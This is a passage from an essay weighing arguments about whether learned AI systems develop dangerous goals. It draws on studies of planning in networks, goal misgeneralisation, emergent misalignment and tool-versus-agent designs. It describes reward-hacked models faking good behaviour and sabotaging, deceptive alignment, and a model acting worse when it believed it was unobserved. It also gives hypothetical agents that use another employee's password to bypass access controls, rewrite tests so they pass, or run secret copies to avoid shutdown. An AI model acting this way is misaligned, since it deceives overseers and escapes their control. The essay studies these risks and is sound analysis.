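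The Leela result is good evidence that gradient descent can produce look-ahead, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers deliberately chose difficult puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. Leela also learned from moves that an earlier system had found by searching, so its training rewarded it for imitating a system that searches.

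### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. Pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable, because the player can't pull it out. The Sokoban networks in these studies learned by trial and error, without a search algorithm to imitate. Their designers gave them neither a model of how the board changes nor a planning procedure.

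In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the routes the network chose. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers adjusted its activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to mark the start of the long route with the direction to follow. Depending on the layer they adjusted, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. Random adjustments of similar size succeeded 4% to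 34% of the time.

Some of the planned routes changed before the player had moved far. In one level, the network first planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. After a few more rounds of calculation, it planned a longer route for the first box. Making the player stand still for five steps improved the plans, as one would expect if a search were still running. Bush and colleagues also ran a test very close to the maze test, adding a wall partway through a level to block an obvious route. The network replaced the blocked route with one that went around the wall.

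These plans reached much further than Leela's. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to calculate. Training had rewarded this habit.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism. The network draws routes a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it. The researchers identified 59 groups of activations, called channels, that held the plan. Wiping the information stored in them reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%,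 compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the gap.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers extend it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that lengthen routes by 1.4. A table of stored responses would not scale to a larger board this way.

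The Sokoban network comes close to being a mesa-optimiser, since it proposes routes, rejects bad ones and follows those that remain. It's less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. Its preference for routes that connect boxes to targets seems to be spread over the weights that start, extend and erase routes, with no separate part that scores finished plans.

The results fit some of the predictions made by Hubinger and colleagues, because Sokoban levels vary a great deal and this kind of network carries information from one step to the next. But memory is evidently not essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without that design, and Leela handles each position in a single pass. During the first 50 million steps of training, the plans became easier to read at about the same rate as the network got better at using extra thinking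 time. This suggests that gradient descent can build a search gradually, through small steps.

### Rhymes and short answers

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could therefore begin a line of verse without having chosen a rhyme, and choose one only at the end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They translated the model's activations into *features*, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

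When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, so the model had been choosing earlier words to lead to the rhyme. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

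In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this finding depended on a few examples from a single model that outsiders can't inspect. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over many first lines with each ending, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the model's activations at one point near the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the push, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

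To check that the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, it chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. They found a similar effect in short answers. When they steered a model from "eye" to "heart" at the end of a question, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before writing the noun.

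Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and already present, though weaker, in models with 1 billion weights. I find some of the tests less convincing than others.

In every model, the researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line. But the model also stores that word's sound there, so the intervention may have changed the sound it was rhyming with, and it could then have chosen its words as it went along, without a plan. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound. Interventions there had a strong effect only in two sizes of Google's Gemma models.

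*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a related distinction between information about future words that a probe can read and information that affects the output. It finds that a model may have plenty of readable information without having any place where changing it changes the output, and that such places appear only in models of particular sizes and designs. The same caution applies to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), which trained language models to write plans. Probes could identify valid actions from the models' activations, but this doesn't establish that the models use the information.

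All of this work covers a line of verse, a short answer or a small formal puzzle, so it provides little evidence about how a language model organises several hours of programming. A model can also write out its steps before it acts, and these written plans can be much longer. To find out whether models follow them consistently, we have to look at their behaviour on long tasks.

### Collections of heuristics

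The Anthropic researchers also found direct evidence of heuristics inside a network when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the total was near 92. Another part looked up that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

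That calculation works well without any search. Jenner and colleagues note earlier evidence that networks with designs like Leela's tend to add up the results of many short, simple calculations. They expected heuristics to be enough for many chess positions, so they filtered their puzzles heavily.

Heuristics and look-ahead can also compete within one network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the Leela tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move emerges partway through the network's calculation but is not the final choice. It attributes these failures to learned move preferences that override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a working planner and still not act on its results.

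Maar and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that a language model spends a fixed amount of time on each token and so can't be doing principled reasoning by itself. Some planning problems need far more calculation than others, so this is a good argument that one pass through a network can't solve them all. But it doesn't rule out short searches. Leela also does a fixed amount of calculation, and its 15 layers are enough to look several moves ahead. The Sokoban network can calculate more whenever the player delays, and a language model can do so whenever it writes out its reasoning.

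The evidence suggests that a trained network can be both a planner and a bundle of heuristics. Leela seems to be both, and the Sokoban network solved fewer levels whether researchers disrupted its planning channels or its other channels. In language models, the planning that researchers have confirmed so far is shallow compared with what the models can do, so either the models rely mostly on heuristics or current methods miss much of their planning.

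### From short plans to lasting goals

Omohundro's robot needs the ability to plan, a goal of winning games next year, and the knowledge that someone could unplug it before then. None of these experiments found a goal or knowledge like that. Leela looks ahead to choose a single move, the Sokoban plans extend only to the end of the level, and the rhyme plans only to the end of the line.

Bush and colleagues ran one test that makes the Sokoban network look particularly unlike Omohundro's robot. They gave it boards with no player, so its actions could have no effect. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, and on some boards the routes later disappeared. This suggests that the presence of boxes and targets is enough to trigger planning, whether or not a plan could achieve anything.

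Short plans can still produce persistent behaviour. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied sees only the current position, with no memory of earlier moves. Yet it works towards a win from a very wide range of positions and adjusts when the opponent gets in the way. That makes it *goal-directed* in the ordinary sense of tending to bring about one outcome from many starting points despite obstacles. It doesn't need a plan for the whole game, because each short calculation favours winning.

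Leela, like other chess engines, can only plan chess moves. Language models can do a wider range of things, but the plans researchers have traced inside them are shorter. So the best evidence for learned planning comes from systems that couldn't use it to do much harm.

Finally, a program that searches may search for different things at different times. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a program a coherent objective, but they admit it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. In one of the Gemma models, the components that carry the plan for a rhyme contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. A language model could contain many small planners like these, each with its own target, and no goal that connects them.

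## What goals a program has when nobody chose them

Supporters of the limited-danger argument find it reassuring that nobody gave learned programs a utility function, but their opponents find it alarming, because the designer of an ideal agent can at least choose what it pursues. The designer of Omohundro's chess robot made the mistake of rewarding only wins, but a colleague could see this in the utility function and correct it before anyone switches the robot on. Engineers can't check a trained program this way. Even in the small Sokoban network, researchers found no single place that held its preference for moving boxes onto targets. If a larger program has come to favour an outcome nobody intended, its developers may find out only when it acts.

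### Grown rather than crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most forceful recent version of this reply in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted in Lawfare's review, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. One of their main reasons is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", so developers don't know what the trained weights will do.

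*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain the problem. Natural selection could produce an urge to hoard nuts far more easily than a brain that understands winter, eating and mating well enough to hoard nuts as part of a plan to survive and have offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise keeps whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They suspect that this is partly why language models flatter people. Training often rewarded flattering answers, so developers who wanted a helpful model got something more like an urge to flatter. That urge can do serious harm when the user is close to psychosis.

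They add that the training data fit "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" equally well. Even a training process that produced only careful long-term planners could therefore give them the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the limited-danger argument's second premise. They guess that today's models have squirrel-like impulses, and that a superintelligence made by gradient descent would probably pass through a similar stage and inherit a mess of badly aimed goals. But they don't think such disorder would protect people. They expect a persistent and capable system to pursue something that looks pointless to people, and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

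*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes the company Mechanize's complaint that the book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The criticism is fair for the last step of the book's argument, from misdirected urges to extinction, which no experiment has tested. But researchers have tested the earlier claim that training can produce a competent program with the wrong goal.

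### The coin and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they called *goal misgeneralisation*. In an unfamiliar situation, a program keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. They distinguished this from failures in which the program stops doing anything sensible, such as when a maze program walks into a wall.

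Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received only the pixels on the screen as input. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The game generated new levels automatically, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

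The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same rewards in training, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. The program missed the coin less often than a program that couldn't see it would have, so the coin did have some influence.

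To find out what the program was heading for, the researchers let the player pass through the wall at the end of the level. The training method used two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest estimates when the player stood next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. If the actor had been aiming for the wall too, it would have stopped there, but all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The same training had given the two parts different substitutes for the intended goal.

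A second game shows how a program can come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. In Keys and Chests, the player explores a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so a program that grabbed every key did well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

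*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the same game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training-like levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the revealing ones. With few keys, a program that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests. With many keys, it makes long detours to collect them and opens the chests later. Developers who saw only the first kind of level would have little sign that anything was wrong.

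Calling these tendencies goals may seem generous, given that some utility function fits any behaviour. Langosco and colleagues offered a stricter test, which compares two explanations of the path a program took. The "agent" explanation assumes that the program is trying to achieve some goal R, and averages over the possible goals:

P(path | agent) = Σ_R P(path | R) × P(R)

The "device" explanation averages in the same way over arbitrary rules for choosing moves. A program counts as misgeneralising if it earns little reward and the agent explanation fits its path better than the device explanation does.

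Langosco and colleagues calculated how probable each program's path was under the agent and device explanations, using a small grid where the possible goals were squares to reach. One program kept walking to the square where the target used to be. Its path was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, and the probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. Another program had memorised one route and moved at random when off it, and its probability of being an agent was only 0.07. The test works because it considers only simple goals, much as Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

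In CoinRun, the program became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of training levels put it in a random place. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the program pursue coins anywhere. Reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze game where training had always put the cheese in the upper right corner. The program kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

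These were small networks playing simple games, and the researchers had deliberately arranged the coincidences and knew which one to break. In another maze, they trained a program to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training hadn't determined whether colour or shape mattered, and a developer who hadn't thought of the question would have had no reason to add levels that settled it.

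### What reward does to a program

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, but doesn't normally become something the program is trying to get. On this view, it is a mistake to say that the CoinRun program wanted reward and was wrong about where to find it.

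The simplest version of the training rule makes this clearer. After each action, it changes every weight as follows:

new weight = old weight + step size × reward that followed × slope of the action's log-probability

The slope shows which way to change the weight to make that action more likely. The reward controls only the size of the change. Suppose a CoinRun player runs right, jumps over a pit, reaches the coin and earns a reward of 10. The rule makes running and jumping more likely in similar situations, but it doesn't specify that the goal was to reach the coin.

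A program may understand that breaking into the computer that calculates its reward would produce an enormous score, yet have no tendency to do so. If it never tried this in training, reward never reinforced the behavior. Similarly, people can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still not want to take it.

Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope developed this into a theory that values are a collection of drives, each activated by particular situations. The Keys and Chests program fits this description. It had a strong tendency to collect keys and a weaker one to open chests, and this balance worked well only when keys were scarce.

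This theory gives some support to the argument that the danger is limited. A drive that switches on when a key is in view doesn't involve calculating how many more keys the program could collect later if it stayed running. But a language model's drives could concern much broader things, such as finishing tasks or pleasing the user. Drives can also conflict, and a system that can reflect on the conflict may settle it by adopting a more consistent plan.

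Turner's argument is also about what to expect by default. Training could still produce a program that pursues reward. If trying to work out what the scorer will reward led to high scores on many different tasks, the training rule would strengthen that habit like any other.

### Evolution, breeding and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares use humans as their main evidence that a selection process can produce minds with aims other than what it selects for. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of food. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, and the gap between what they enjoyed and what nourished them mattered little until they invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in the same way once they have more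 options.

*A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement, answers the objection that many people do want children by pointing out that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and most tyrants didn't use their power to father thousands of children. It then describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would suggest that parents care about their children but hardly at all about their genes. They fear that a superintelligence's kindness would have as little to do with real kindness as having a DNA-free child has to do with genetic fitness.

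The thought experiment clearly shows the difference between a goal and its substitute, but the outcome isn't obviously bad for the parents or the children. It is a disaster only when judged by what natural selection favors, and natural selection has no interests of its own. With AI, people are in natural selection's position, so the main question is whether developers have better tools than it had.

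Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI developers have far better tools for shaping what a system learns than evolution had. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that will do the job, while evolution adjusts genes, which set up a brain that then learns by itself. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one small change to the mix of genes per generation, and the animal's death erases nearly everything its brain learned.

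Pope mainly argues against the prediction that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, as human capabilities did when culture began to preserve what each generation had learned. He calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On values, he argues that developers could repeat evolution's failure only through a design he compares to a car with landmines for hubcaps. They would have to create an inner learning process whose own loss function ignored human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the training around it, and then let it run unsupervised.

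A related objection is that AI developers can look for unwanted behaviour and penalise it, as a summary of Pope's argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out. Evolution couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream, because our ancestors had no ice cream. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replaces natural selection with a breeder, who decides what environments the animals encounter. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepts most of these facts about evolution but still considers evolution a reasonable analogy for programs that acquire the wrong goal.

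The CoinRun results support both sides. Gradient descent adjusted every weight in the network directly, with no brain learning on its own in between, and the network still learned to go right, so direct access to the weights doesn't guarantee the intended goal. But the researchers largely corrected the problem by changing one level in fifty, and nobody could make such a correction during evolution. Developers are in a much better position than evolution if they can foresee the situation in which the intended goal and its substitute will lead to different behavior, but otherwise their position is similar.

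Even a breeder who controls the environment can be fooled. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes an example from Charles Ofria. He was studying *digital organisms*, small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. For one experiment, he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

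Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed the test and then multiplied quickly in the main population. When he made the test inputs random, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population.

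Selection in this experiment kept whatever survived the test, including behaviour that defeated the test's purpose. No organism had a plan or knew it was being tested. A language model's good behaviour in an evaluation could come from the same process.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a co-author of *The Selfish Machine*, thinks comparing AI with living things is misleading. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says the word "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and are tied to self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. He says these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. A language model, for example, does nothing until it receives a request.

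Boudry is right that we shouldn't assume a survival instinct in a program that never had to survive. But the program trained to play CoinRun reliably ran past the coin, even though nobody programmed it to and it had no interest in staying alive. He also concedes that developers, like traditional dog breeders, may select behaviour they like without understanding what produces it.

### Small lessons that change a model's character

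Language models differ from these game-playing programs because they learn to imitate people before anyone trains them with rewards. Narrow training can therefore affect them in ways that are hard to imagine in a program trained only on coins and walls.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, the models said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Training a model on a harmless quirk can also have wider effects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

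Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation. To predict text written by and about people, a model must learn to simulate many different characters, which they call *personas*. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Each training example is also evidence about what the Assistant is like. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, so training a model on that behaviour makes it more likely to simulate a malicious character in other tasks too.

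The theory predicts that training a model on insecure code will not make it broadly misaligned if the user in the training data explicitly asks for such code, because writing it is then no longer evidence of malice. Researchers have confirmed this. The code is the same with or without the request, so the misalignment is hard to explain by the code alone.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (late 2025) found a similar effect in training tasks the company uses in practice. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt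 sabotage. Standard safety training fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

The remedy was again to change what the cheating implied. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would go wrong this way. But it counts against the third premise of the limited-danger argument, since a narrow fault in a few coding tasks led to sabotage and deception well outside them.

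The same results fit poorly with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect goals that look alien and pointless, because these models turned into recognisable villains. Marks and colleagues describe an even clearer case. They made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued the sentence with "making paperclips". Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, so they conclude that the goal came from stories about AI.

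They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers. On one view, the network only simulates the Assistant, much as a computer runs a program. On another, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant when that serves them. If the second view is right, the aims that matter are the network's own, and the villainous characters in these experiments reveal little about them.

### Many motives or one

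Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this line of research to argue against the classic case for AI risk in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026). Amodei says that pessimists assume, without saying so, that a model will fix on a single narrow goal and derive all its actions from it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex than that. Models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, and later training can teach them how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve.

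Amodei still sees a real risk from learned models, because some of their strange behaviours will be persistent and focused, and some of those will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. It might simply have a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power would help it achieve anything. But he rejects the claim that theory alone makes such outcomes inevitable or even probable.

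His critics say he has misdescribed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a reply from Yudkowsky, who says the number of things a superintelligence wants makes no difference. A machine might maximise

U = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks

and a hundred other terms could follow. More metal and more energy would help with all of them, so it would have the same reasons to seize resources as a machine that wanted only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it's easier to explain. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defends Amodei against the charge that he attacked a straw man.

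Yudkowsky's reply answers Amodei's objection to the word "single", because a machine that maximises a sum with a hundred terms is still an expected utility maximiser. It does not answer the rest of the objection, which is that a model may not choose its actions by working backwards from outcomes at all. On Turner's account, for example, a model trained to write software has habits that produce good software. It could understand an argument that taking over the world would guarantee the software got written, and still just write the software.

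Mowshowitz replies that power is useful to almost anyone, including a system that tries to be virtuous or follow rules. He also expects psychological complexity to fade as AI systems improve, because it's a way of coping with limitations they won't always have. As evidence, he notes that people act more like optimisers in the areas where they become very skilled.

A chess grandmaster may be single-minded at the board but doesn't usually become single-minded about everything else. Nobody has shown that a model's other motives disappear as it becomes more capable, but the studies of personas cover only current models.

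Amodei would rather shape a model's motives than wait to see which ones survive. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the values, principles and character it should have. If this works, the developers have chosen the model's goals, at least in outline. But it is difficult to check whether it has worked. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and that when researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse.

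## Whether trained systems stay tools or become agents

Developers have less reason to worry about a program's goals if it can only answer questions. A translation program only produces translations, whatever odd aims it has picked up. Researchers call such a system a *tool*, and they call a system that chooses actions and carries them out an *agent*. The argument that learned systems pose limited danger is most convincing for tools, so it matters whether a capable tool can remain a tool.

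Suppose a text predictor has learned from a huge archive of programmers' work, including their code, commands and error messages. An engineer pastes in a report that customers can't log in. The predictor continues the text as a programmer probably would, with a diagnosis and a corrected line of code. The engineer reads it and decides what to do, so the predictor is so far a tool.

### Many services instead of one mind

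In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that theorists picture advanced AI as a mind because they borrowed an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes thinking instead about services, systems that each perform a bounded task. Together, these services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. One service would be developing new services, so the technology could improve rapidly without any single system rewriting itself. Agents would be one product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

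For the login fault, one service might find the cause, another write a fix and a third test it, with the engineer approving the result. Each could be far better than any person at its own job. Drexler gives the example of translation. Extensive knowledge of the world improves a translation system but doesn't widen its task.

Drexler also denies that such a collection would behave like one big utility maximiser, because the group needn't maximise a utility function even if every service in it does. Boudry quotes Drexler's later remark that a single AI system may involve dozens of models that start up for brief tasks, with no persistent entity among them.

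But the persistence can come from outside the models. Suppose the login services all read and update one list of unfinished jobs. Each model runs for only a few seconds, but the list keeps the work directed at the same result for weeks, much as a company can finish a building after the people who started it have left.

Drexler acknowledges that services bring ample risks, such as empowering malicious people or making dangerous agents easier to build, and he thinks the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* still argues that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents. A summary posted under *How and why to read Drexler on AI* criticizes him for not exploring when people might want agents anyway.

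### Programs that imitate people

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend predictors like the one in the login example. Their argument has three premises:

1. An advanced program trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.

Training pushes a program to imitate people well, and one that took over the world and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person.

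Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve one part of the predictor taking control of the rest. Yudkowsky has argued that a program able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must have that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that humans plan a bit lazily, and that their plans are nothing like ones that use every available resource. They add that a planning routine only outputs a plan. To predict a programmer's next keystrokes, the predictor might work out which ones would rent more servers, but no servers get rented unless something sends those keystrokes.

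Yudkowsky has also suggested that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might try to seize more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever had visible effects inside the calculation, so the simplest account of its experience is that they affect nothing else. This holds even though the part could know a lot about the Earth, since it helps predict people who live there.

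The AI researcher David Krueger proposed that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a predictor might wrongly learn the first. Cohen and Hutter think the training data would correct this mistake, because the best possible way might involve taking over the world to be sure of success, and no human has ever done that.

The hardest case is what Hubinger and colleagues described as *deceptive alignment*, in which a program with its own goal might behave well in training so that training doesn't change the goal, then pursue it after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples involved reinforcement learning. In an imitator, the scheming part's only useful job during training would be to approve the human imitation every time. They say that job needs no intelligence, so training would tend to put those weights to better use.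 They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

I think the first premise is less secure than the rest of the argument. Records of people's behavior show how one programmer acts, but a company might run 10,000 copies of the predictor at once. No human has been in that position, so the data don't establish what a good imitation would do there. The conclusion also covers only extinction and not other harms, since a good imitation of a thief would still steal. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. Many current language models have been trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument covers only part of their training.

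### Scientist AI

A system trained to imitate people may pick up their motives along with their skills. To avoid this, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One component generates theories that could account for the data. The other weighs what those theories predict and answers questions with probabilities.

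They suggest using it to speed up research and to check the actions of other AI systems. The check adds up the risk across theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

Suppose a software agent is about to delete an old table of customer records. One theory, with probability 0.95, is that nothing uses the table, so deleting it is harmless. The other, with probability 0.05, is that the payment system still reads from it, so deleting it would certainly do harm. The total risk is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%. If the company's limit is 1%, the check blocks the deletion, whereas a system that relied only on its most probable theory would have allowed it.

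The Scientist AI design removes the motive for harm from the component that answers questions. But somebody could ask that component how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed, then have a script carry out the most likely one. Together, the component and the script would select actions by their expected results, which is close to the definition of an ideal agent. Whether a Scientist AI stays a tool therefore depends on what people connect to it.

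### A predictor in a loop

A short script is enough to turn the login predictor into an agent. The script sends the predictor the fault report and a list of available commands, runs whatever command it writes, adds the result to the text and sends the text back for the next command. The script repeats this until the login test passes. A file of notes lets the agent continue the next day.

The predictor's weights haven't changed, and it still only predicts what a programmer would type, but its predictions now alter files. The combined system also works towards a functioning login page from many starting points and tries something else when a command fails, so it is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Boudry's point that a language model sits idle until someone prompts it is true of the predictor, but in the combined system the script prompts it. The script also sends the keystrokes, the step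 missing from Yudkowsky's argument about planning routines.

This agent is still an imitator, so it should give up or ask for help about as often as a programmer would. It may also be unreliable. If it picks a good next step 95% of the time and can't recover from a bad one, it completes a 40-step job about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Developers who want it to finish long jobs have a good reason to train it on results.

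### Training on long tasks

Suppose the developers now use reinforcement learning and reward the system only if the login test passes at the end of a session. As in CoinRun, the reward strengthens whatever actions came before it, whether or not a human would have taken them.

During training, the system may sometimes refuse the agent access to a file. In some sessions, the agent stops and asks for permission, but nobody is there to answer, so it gets no reward. In others, it finds another employee's password in an old file, uses it and finishes the job. Training makes the second response more likely, so the agent becomes more persistent than the people it first learned from. This can happen even if nobody told it to get around access controls and it has no general wish for power.

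*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a specialised program can't turn into a general agent by itself. The paper uses "desire" to mean a disposition to bring something about. A program can gain new beliefs by learning, but it can get a new desire only from the desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. The chess program AlphaZero desires a winning position, and from that it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to persuade more people to play against it, however good at chess it becomes.

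This is a good reason not to expect a finished chess engine to develop wider ambitions. It is less reassuring about the login agent, because training is itself an outside influence. Developers who reward an agent for finishing thousands of different tasks may give it a disposition that works in many settings, such as a tendency to get past whatever blocks a task. Many developers in 2026 are also deliberately trying to create a general agent, which the paper says is possible but unlikely to happen by mistake.

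### When the best answer is a plan

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* quotes Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* (2014) that agent-like behaviour could emerge "spontaneously and haphazardly" from powerful search processes, without anyone building an agent. Bostrom meant both searches for a solution that meets a user's criterion and searches for a way to organise the machine's own work.

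The login system can illustrate the first kind even without its loop. Suppose the engineer asks for the plan most likely to get the test passing by Monday. The system generates thousands of plans and estimates each one's chance of success. Repairing the fault scores 90%. Repairing it while secretly running a second copy of the job on rented servers, in case someone stops the first, scores 96%. Rewriting the test so that it always passes scores 99%, so the system recommends it. If the engineer rules out changes to the test, the system recommends the plan with the secret copy. Although the system has only answered a question, that plan describes an agent that protects itself from being switched off.

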